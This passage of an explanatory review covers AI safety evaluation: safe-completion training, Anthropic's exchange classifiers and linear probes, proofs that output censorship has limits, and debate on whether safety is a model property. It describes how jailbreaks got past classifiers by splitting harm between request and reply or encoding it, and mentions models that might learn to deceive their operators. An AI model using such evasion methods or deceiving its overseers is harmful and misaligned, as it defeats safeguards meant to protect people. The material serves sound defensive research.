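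However, the reply in the second row breaks the policy slightly and still earns a higher reward than the best reply that complies. The formula therefore gives severe violations little or no reward, but it can reward a mild violation that makes a reply more helpful. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline replies.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit activities. They compared two pairs of models, and each model answered every prompt four times. The models in the controlled pair were meant to differ only in the type of safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, training data and general ability. A grading model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each reply safe or unsafe, and scored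 the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe replies | Production pair: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

*(Each entry compares the model trained on safe-completions with the one trained on refusals.)*

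The controlled pair is the better evidence for the method, because the larger gains in the production pair may be partly due to GPT-5 being a stronger model. In the controlled pair, the safety gain was on dual-use prompts, as expected from the argument about intent. However, the new method produced slightly more unsafe replies to malicious prompts about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates mild violations, but they did not test that explanation.

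The jump in helpfulness on malicious prompts is largely a result of the scoring. A flat refusal scores 1 by definition, safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3. A model that learned to add a sensible alternative to every refusal would gain a point or two without helping anyone do harm.

The researchers also graded how harmful the unsafe replies were, which recovers some of the information about severity that a violation rate leaves out. GPT-5 Thinking made fewer mistakes than o3, and they were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

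A model trained to satisfy a policy will do well when a grader applies the same policy. To check for this, the team showed 2,000 of the prompts and their replies to human reviewers, who used their own judgement without seeing the policy. For the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of the replies safe with the new training and 87% with the old. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%, and called the rest ties. The results for the production pair were similar. So the improvement doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition of safety, although reviewers still judged about one reply in ten unsafe.

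The training OpenAI calls "output-centric" still takes the user's intent into account. If a user states a clear wish to hurt someone, the policy requires the model to refuse, even when the information is general enough to give to anybody else. Both grading models see the prompt as well as the reply, so the score depends on both.

By September 2026, whether an output was acceptable also depended on who the user was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can apply stricter refusal rules to users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The model also has tighter limits on subjects including eating disorders and age-restricted goods for users who appear to be under 18. Some of its tests use conversations that reveal a harmful intention only when read as a whole. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single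 model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has added safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Under rules like these, the same text can be acceptable for one reader and a violation for another, so a grader who sees only the text cannot tell whether it breaks the rules.

### Reading the request and the reply together

The same problem arises in live products, where a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, may check messages as they pass. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed, and uses it to generate artificial examples for training the classifiers.

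According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of these classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one *universal* jailbreak, a strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

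That generation had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Further testing revealed attacks that got past both, because the harm showed only when someone read the request and the reply together. The same was true of the cashew sauce, but that was a mistake by the app, whereas these attackers separated the pieces on purpose.

Anthropic's remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and then uses it as context to check the reply while the model is still writing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack both this system and one with separate classifiers. The attackers had eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries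 with separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power.

Those numbers are small. Even if the two systems were equally robust and each discovery was independent of the others, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read replies than the separate output classifier did, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model and not from the extra context. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the team doubts that this made much difference. A lower refusal rate is a second sign that the context helps, since a request can also show that a dangerous-looking reply is harmless. On real traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared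 with 0.073% for the separate classifiers.

To reduce computation, the team put a lighter check in front of the more demanding one. In the final system, this first check is a *linear probe*. While a language model works on a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. If the score is high, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. About 5.5% of traffic goes to this second stage.

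The probe reads the model's internal processing of the input and output, not the input and output themselves. The team found that the probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other, so the probe and a classifier each catch some of what the other misses.

The probe has to classify a reply before it is complete, which makes it awkward to train because the training data label only whole exchanges. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns dangerous. If every word counted equally, training would push the probe to score the shared paragraph as half dangerous. The team therefore gave most of the weight to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm, and averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a reply flagged.

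| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (separate classifiers = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe first | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

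The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it, spending an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

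The strength of that last result as evidence depends on who the attackers were. Attackers in the paid programme had not found a jailbreak of that strength for the two-stage version in the third row either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The record also covers only one family of dangers, in which a specialist can write down fairly precisely what a harmful answer contains, whereas nobody could write an equally precise rule for calorie totals.

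### What a reader of text cannot know

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that judging a text by its meaning has limits that no amount of classifier training can remove. They use "censorship" to mean any check that lets permitted text through and replaces everything else, for example with "I am unable to answer".

Their main argument starts from the fact that meaning depends on the reader. If two people have agreed on a code, "add two onions" can mean anything they like. It seems reasonable to require that if a text is forbidden, a coded version of it is also forbidden for any reader who can decode it. But a checker that sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the reader has can't rule out that a given text is a coded version of a forbidden one. If it forbids one text, it must therefore forbid every other text too, so it has to forbid everything or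 nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can follow whatever code the user describes. Models made many mistakes at this in 2023, though Glukhov and colleagues expected software tools to help. An attacker who uses disguise to get past the checker may still receive a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the sort that had troubled the older classifiers, and Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

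The proof also sets such a high standard that its checker has to ban a curry recipe because someone might have a code that turns it into something else. A company that wants to reduce harm can accept that remote possibility and allow the recipe.

A checker that also reads the request has a better chance, because the request may contain the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such checkers, but they point to a different obstacle. A theorem in computer science implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way. The theorem is relevant because users can include programs in their requests and models can write them. It does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is still hard in practice.

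Reading whole exchanges does not help when each exchange is harmless on its own. Suppose a man asks the recipe app what goes into a friend's favourite curry, and on another day asks which sauces contain cashews. Both answers could appear in an ordinary cookbook. But if the friend is allergic to cashews and the man means to harm him, the answers together are part of a plan. The app cannot detect this because only the man knows how the two questions are connected.

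Glukhov and colleagues add that this works only for someone who already knows how the pieces fit together. A model that can print the alphabet has supplied every component of every forbidden text, but a reader gains nothing from the letters because he would already need to know the text to assemble it. The example suggests that how dangerous an answer is depends on the difference it makes to a particular reader. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) developed this into a measure of how much a set of replies adds to what an attacker already knew, and proved that any defence which guarantees a limit on that gain must also make the model less useful.

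Output checks can still be useful. An impossibility proof rules out a perfect checker, but the drop from 86% to 4.4% did not require one. Glukhov and colleagues themselves say that developers can reduce the risks, and they recommend established computer security methods, such as controlling access and monitoring what users do. These methods provide some of the information about the reader that is missing from the text.

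Output tests are also easy to repeat. A public competition with hundreds of attackers takes months to organise, but a developer can send a stored set of prompts to each new model and have another model grade the replies. Anthropic ran its harmful prompts on five recent models, and Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.8 (96.34% against 97.46%). The company traced the difference mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating, where Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail than it should have. The consumer chatbot's instructions partly correct this, but developers who build their own products on the model have to add similar instructions themselves.

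## Is safety a property of the model or of its setting?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe without knowing where people will use it. They disputed the assumption that safety is a property of the model, which developers can secure by working on the model. In their view, this assumption is so common among AI researchers that hardly anyone states it. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

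### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person. But the email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document, as honest colleagues' emails do every day. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't have to show to the model.

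Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that context determines whether a model's help is being misused. The model often lacks that context, because the person misusing it chooses what to reveal. It therefore cannot separate misuse from ordinary use, and the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse all emails. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which have existed for decades.

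The step from missing context to an inability to decide follows from Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability. After the model has read a request, the odds that it came from a criminal are:

Odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | criminal) / P(text | honest user)

If criminals and honest users are equally likely to send a given text, reading it doesn't change the odds that the sender is a criminal. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100,000 people send the same request for an email about an urgent deadline, and 100 of them are phishing. The odds that a given sender is phishing are 1 to 999 both before and after the model reads the request. Better training cannot change this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

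Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biological attacks and disinformation. Someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them and spread the result, and most of the questions involved are about ordinary bioengineering. On disinformation, they cite social media research which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could therefore use a truthful model to summarise the news and add the misleading frame himself.

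The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, including crime and cheating on homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely on it for legal or medical advice. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for outputs that are bad however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text.

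They first listed intimate images made without a person's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think developers can reasonably block all nudity, because this would affect honest users much less than blocking emails would.

This correction reveals a gap in the argument, because a model that cannot tell honest requests from dishonest ones may still do best to refuse them all if the harm is bad enough. In the phishing example, a blanket refusal stops 100 criminals and turns away 99,900 honest users, so it is worthwhile only if one phishing email does more than 999 times the damage of one needless refusal. Few people would accept that trade for office emails, which a criminal can also write himself, but people might accept it for instructions that could help start an epidemic. Deciding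 where a defence belongs therefore requires comparing the harm from misuse with the harm from needless refusals, as well as knowing what context the model lacks.

Besides moving the main defences outside the model, the essay recommends assessing *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. In earlier work with a larger group, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The first judgement concerned the models of early 2024 and would need repeating for current ones. The essay also recommends using red teaming for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than to test whether a model can be misused, since any model can be.

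They also want outsiders to lead the red teaming. When a developer finds its model giving a dangerous answer, it can retrain the model and avoid bad press. But it has a reason not to build the best possible hacking tool around its model, because it may learn that it is about to sell something dangerous that it cannot fix.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

Safety engineers had come to a similar view by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, wrote that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering*, 2014). She calls safety *emergent*, meaning that it arises when components interact in a larger context. She told the industrial automation magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". Her accident model, described in *System safety* (2018), therefore shifts the engineer's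 task from preventing failures to enforcing constraints on the whole system's behavior.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied these ideas to AI. His paper *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from Leveson's rule that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. His later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), gives an example of each half. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still be used to persecute people. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights stay safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

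Leveson's method also supplies a checklist for whatever controls a process, whether a person or a program. The controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and an accurate enough model of it. Dobbe applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, and it had no representation of what a false accusation would do to a family. Many families went deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. The recipe app that orders meals also falls short of the checklist, because it has no way to observe what people eat.

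Two fatal car crashes are the best-known evidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the technical failures in each crash with the conclusions of the US National Transportation Safety Board. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway. The Board's findings included the driver's overreliance on the automation and a design that let him stop paying attention for long periods.

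The perception software also failed in both crashes, and software that recognised the pedestrian or the truck might have saved a life. As with the cashew sauce, any one of several changes could have been enough. Raji and Dobbe reply that both companies were in effect testing their products in public, where everyone should expect such errors, so they needed safeguards to catch them.

Another of their cases is weaker evidence for locating risk in the setting. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson that learned from medical guidelines and journals, because privacy law prevented it from using patient records. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, Watson's advice did not adapt. That is at least as much a problem with Watson's inputs as with the hospital.

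In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two approaches. *Downstream* safety, the traditional approach, assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream* safety, which developers of general-purpose models mostly practise, involves testing what a model can do and adding controls before anyone knows its final use.

McDermid and colleagues show why the setting matters by imagining the same humanoid robot in two jobs. In a care home it needs a limit on the force it can use, because it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. An engineer who examined only the robot could not tell which safeguard mattered more.

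They don't want downstream safety to replace upstream safety. They would like upstream testers to pass on a list of the ways a model tends to go wrong, so downstream engineers can work out what each failure would mean in their own product. For example, upstream tests may show that a model does worse when its surroundings differ from its training data. A carmaker would then have to ask whether the difference between French and German road signs is large enough to matter.

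A single risk can require tests at several levels. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with misinformation. Testers can measure factual accuracy from a model's outputs, but finding out whether people believe a false claim requires studying people, and finding out how the claim spreads requires studying the wider systems that carry it. The paper cites a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations had accounted for human interaction with the AI.

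### What a model carries from one setting to another

In May 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He credits them with several important points but objects to their general claim. He argues that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment. Because deciding between them takes skill, he finds a blanket statement that excludes either one unhelpful.

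O'Keefe asks where someone can best prevent harm, whereas the phishing example is mostly about where someone can detect it. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that defences against misuse belong *primarily* outside the model, and they don't think training models to refuse is useless. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the defence belongs inside the model and how much outside, which can differ from one risk to the next.

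Resistance to prompt injection depends a lot on the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, switching from the previous Opus model to Opus 5 prevented far more breaches than adding safeguards to Opus 5 did, although the same safeguards might also have stopped many of the attacks on the older model. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, favours combining controls on the training data, changes to the model itself and guardrails around the finished system, because each can fail in its own way when used alone.

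A fault in a model also matters more when many products share it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the products share a model. If the failures are independent, all 100 products will almost never fail in the same year, but if every failure would come from one flaw in a shared model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. Someone who assessed each product separately would find the same 1% in both cases and miss the difference. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every kind of transport went wrong at once, and suggest that national AI regulators should look for such risks because no single industry's regulator can.

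Another objection is that openly released models have no fixed setting to assess. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, or *weights*, and build a new system around them. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an electric motor for cars that could drive one wheel, several wheels or an axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car.

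Safeguards in an open model may not hold. Suho Lee, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI models for biology, points out that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards with further training and delete any software around it. Lee concludes that most of the remaining controls are outside the model, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. This is a forum comment, not a study, but if it is right, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should give little weight to its refusals and consider what it could do in the most dangerous setting someone might realistically build for it.

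Some risks come from what a model tends to do, as well as from what people ask of it. A *disposition* is a tendency that an object has even when nothing triggers it, as a glass in a cupboard is still fragile. The planted backdoors described earlier are dispositions, and every copy of the model has them. A model could also learn in training to deceive the people who run it, or to pursue goals that nobody wanted, and it would carry that tendency into every product built on it.

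In a 2024 proposal for AI safety cases, which McDermid and colleagues review, Clymer and colleagues make a model's dispositions part of the argument for safety. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would prevent one. If neither is true, the developer can still argue that the model is *trustworthy*, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it robustly behaves as intended. Assessing only one well-controlled product would not establish this claim about the model's disposition.

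The more a system can do, the more its safety depends on what the model is disposed to do. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* argues that if engineers build a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter how clever the model is or what it is thinking, because the system won't let it do anything else. This is correct for a system that only labels photographs. But a single word can matter a great deal when it approves a loan or a change to a bank's software, and people buy general-purpose agents precisely because their outputs are not limited to two.

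### Systems that see more of the context

The phishing argument depends on the model having little information beyond the request, as was usual in early 2024. Newer systems may remember earlier conversations, read a user's files and open web pages. If an agent both writes the email and builds the fake login page, its context includes both parts of the crime. GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, can also consider whether OpenAI has flagged a user.

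In the phishing example, suppose a system that can see people's histories and files flags 80% of the criminals and 1% of the honest users. It would stop 80 criminals and refuse 999 honest requests, or about 12 for each criminal stopped. With only the text, it would refuse 999 honest requests for each criminal stopped. The lower rate contradicts the claim that a model has to refuse all emails to refuse phishing.

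But criminals can respond by opening new accounts and pasting in only the paragraph they want improved. If the system then flags 10% of them, it stops 10 criminals and still refuses 999 honest requests, about 100 for each criminal stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this when they wrote that an adversary can use a model without giving it the details of the context. Extra context therefore helps most against people who are careless or don't expect anyone to look. It also creates a new danger, because a prompt injection could steal the files and memories that help a system recognise misuse.

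Their view of monitoring needs more revision. In a footnote they explained that judging an account after hundreds of queries is easier than judging each query as it arrives, and that analysts can also use evidence from past attacks. They gave this work to patient human investigators, whom they thought no real-time AI system could match. When a model changes its answers because a company has flagged the account, it is no longer easy to say whether the defence is inside the model or outside it. Anthropic's linear probe is also a mixed case, because it is an added safeguard that uses the model's own activations.

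The claim that a model lacks the context to judge misuse is therefore no longer generally true. It still holds when an attacker is careful or runs the model on their own computer, and those cases are enough to support the advice about outside defences and marginal risk. The argument for independent red teaming is unaffected because it doesn't depend on how much context a model has.

### How European law divides the question

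The EU's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. A system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider has in mind, largely determines whether it counts as high-risk. A system for choosing job applicants would generally face the strictest duties, while a recipe app running on the same model normally would not. Article 14, as Kandikatla and Radeljić quote it, requires human oversight to reduce the risks of a high-risk system in its intended use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider therefore cannot ignore a common mistake in using the system just because the product description doesn't mention it.

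The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the model's provider regardless of what products others later build with the model. Providers have additional duties for models with systemic risk, a category the Act ties to high-impact capabilities. The Code of Practice for these models, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, is broader and lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of systemic risk. A *capability* is something the model can do, a *propensity* is something it tends to do, and an *affordance* is something its setting lets it do, such as use a tool. The rules for models therefore require some attention to the setting too.

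In the expression for expected harm, capabilities and propensities affect the output term, P(*y* | *x*, *c*). Affordances are part of the setting, *c*, and also change how severe the consequences are.

In February 2025, while the Code was still a draft, Dobbe doubted that this approach would be enough. He objected that its drafters had separated technical and non-technical measures into different working groups, although accidents often come from the interaction between the two. He also thought that the product-safety standards behind the Act concentrate on technical measures and cannot cover the whole setting. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had criticised product-style regulation on different grounds, arguing that many proposals fail to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. Including affordances in the Code answers part of Dobbe's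 objection, but a provider still cannot know every setting in which its model will run.

McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division of work among regulators. For instance, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency would check an AI system that plans voyages, because the agency knows about ships. The agency has neither the legal powers nor the staff to examine a general-purpose model's effect on elections, so a national AI regulator would examine that effect and share what it learned about the model with the agency.

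### Who answers for the harm

If harm arises between a system and its users, a company may find it convenient to blame the users. Tesla's first statement about the Florida crash heavily emphasized the driver's duty to stay engaged and keep his hands on the wheel. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position *moral crumple zones*. They absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

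Focusing on the model doesn't stop companies from shifting responsibility to others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises approaches that confuse safety with better functionality and so end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers or consumers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a model property partly because it would simplify liability. A company would pay if its model's safety guarantees failed and owe nothing otherwise. Under that rule, the maker of a model that passed its tests could deny responsibility for any harm that followed.

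System safety researchers respond to this worry by looking for the causes of the user's mistake. Leveson argues that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so the way to reduce errors is to change that environment. In the Tesla case, investigators faulted both the driver and a design that let him disengage from driving. Dobbe adds that ordinary users often cannot spot a malfunction, but developers can foresee it once they know it happens. He argues that those who develop or deploy the system are then responsible for preventing the harm. For example, a recipe company that has seen its customers stop typing "no peanuts" can add a confirmation screen, which the customers cannot do themselves.

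This answer works better for mistakes than for crimes. A phisher is plainly to blame for phishing, and the developer of a model that writes good emails can foresee only in general terms that some users will phish. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good account of how to divide liability for misuse. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

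Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that defences outside the model place a burden on the rest of society. For example, now that anyone can generate a realistic video, everybody has to find other ways to judge whether a video is genuine. They think developers are morally obliged to bear part of this burden because they profit from the good uses of AI, but in 2024 they saw no legal way to make developers do so.

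## How is an evaluation of interaction built?

If the people and software around a system affect whether it does harm, a test that leaves them out can miss or exaggerate the harm. Including them makes the test harder to build, because someone has to decide who will talk to the system and how to judge the result from a long record of what happened.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the system's surroundings than the last. The *capability* layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs, filters and training data. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the *systemic impact* layer covers effects on institutions and society. For the recipe app, a capability test would measure how often it suggests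 cashews to someone who can't eat them. An interaction test would check whether cooks notice the mistake. A study of systemic impact might examine whether food companies label their products less carefully once most households rely on an app.

Violation rates and checks of training data belong to the capability layer. Red teaming usually does too, but Weidinger and colleagues point out that it can also measure interaction if the tester records how hard it is for a person to misuse the system. They surveyed the safety evaluations existing in 2023 and placed 85.6% in the capability layer, 9.1% in human interaction and 5.3% in systemic impact.

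*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent count, using different categories. It compares 43 families of tests in recent reports from four AI developers with 360 academic papers that introduced tests between 2024 and 2026. The developers' reports contained relatively more tests of multi-step tasks and interaction, while the academic papers concentrated more on single responses. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029) but small, with an association of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the paper's figures. The paper counts an agent working alone with software as interaction, so the result doesn't show that developers now test much more with people.

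### The ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tested the same applications with and without people. NIST says it studies "the combined system of models and people". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that suited the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, help plan a trip.

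The model-only part, which NIST calls model testing, used 16 prompts written in advance: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. In one meal prompt, the tester asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy, and in another, the tester asked for the same food "the more raw, the better". Some prompts were worded as follow-ups, such as "Actually, this is what I meant", although the tester had written them before the application answered anything.

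NIST (2025) told the red teamers to break the applications' rules. An application failed if it released something it should have withheld or withheld something it should have given. A red teamer could therefore succeed by getting the television chatbot to reveal a plot twist or to refuse to discuss the actors' other shows. In the travel task, the red teamers tried to get confident falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

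Field testers began with a conversation about any topic they liked, then used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a meal around their own dietary restrictions. They stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

### How the answers become a score

After each session, red teamers and field testers filled in a questionnaire. Field testers rated the information from 1 to 7 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and said whether it had conflicted with what they asked for. Red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked. Seven annotators also read the pilot's 508 conversations and answered questions about issues such as broken rules and out-of-date information.

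*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combines all this. NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and arranges the answers in a *measurement tree*. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below. The risk being measured is that the application isn't valid or reliable, meaning it fails to do its job properly, so both unhelpful and unsafe answers raise the score.

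The field test of the Meal Planner application shows how NIST calculated its scores. The annotators' scores on seven questions had a mean of 3.56. The testers' scores on five questions were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, and NIST took their median, 2.03. It then averaged 3.56 and 2.03 to get the field testing score, 2.80. NIST calculated the scores for fixed prompts and red teaming in much the same way, except that it used means throughout and had no user questionnaire for the fixed prompts. The overall score is the highest of the three.

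| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Application B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Application C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each row has a different application and task. Comparing scores within a row is more informative. Fixed prompts alone would have given Pathfinder a quarter of its overall score, TV Spoilers just over half, and Meal Planner all of it.

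The overall score is the highest of the three test results, so an extra test can raise it or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. The overall column therefore cannot show that a system turned out safer with real people than the prompts had suggested, as happened with Meal Planner. The rule is useful because it keeps a high result in one test from being hidden by lower results in the others. A plain average of the three tests would have lowered Meal Planner's score to 4.16. But readers who want to know whether interaction changes the verdict need to look at the separate columns.

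Even those columns don't measure quite the same thing, because the tests with people included extra questions. One extra question asked annotators about superfluous information, and the field-test scores for it were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, so it barely distinguished the applications at all. Annotators answered five questions about all three kinds of test, and averaging only those gives a fairer comparison:

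| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Application B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Application C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

People still found more risk than the fixed prompts revealed in the first two applications and less in the third, but red teaming now has the highest score for TV Spoilers.

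The published field-testing score for TV Spoilers was high mostly because testers gave it middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, each of which became a risk score of 5.00. Their score for having seen spoilers was 0.0. Those middling marks are a reason to improve the product, but they aren't evidence that the application leaked what it was supposed to protect. The field-testing score also depends on using the median. The testers' five scores had a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, field testing would have scored 3.46, and the overall result would have been 3.55, set by red teaming.

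### Why the meal prompts looked worse than the meals

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the high Meal Planner score on fixed prompts. Field testers may have missed problems that annotators would notice, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask when planning a meal.

Annotators also read the field testers' conversations and, on the same five questions, scored them 2.84, compared with 6.30 for the fixed prompts. Testers overlooking mistakes can't explain that difference, because the annotators scored both.

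The other two explanations remain open, and the third is plausible given what the prompts asked. A short list of prompts that includes raw hamburgers has a much larger share of awkward requests than ordinary traffic. The results therefore don't show how often users would encounter the faults, and the same is true of the results from OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts. Greenberg and colleagues also note that the high scores came from small samples.

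The pilot was small in other ways. Greenberg and colleagues mention 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and they did not calculate the uncertainty in the scores, which is one reason they decline to rank the models. When annotators reached the question of whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%). Among the definite answers, 29% were yes, compared with 18% in a separate set of calibrated annotations. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but with this much doubt about a basic judgement, a difference of half a point between two tests shouldn't carry much weight.

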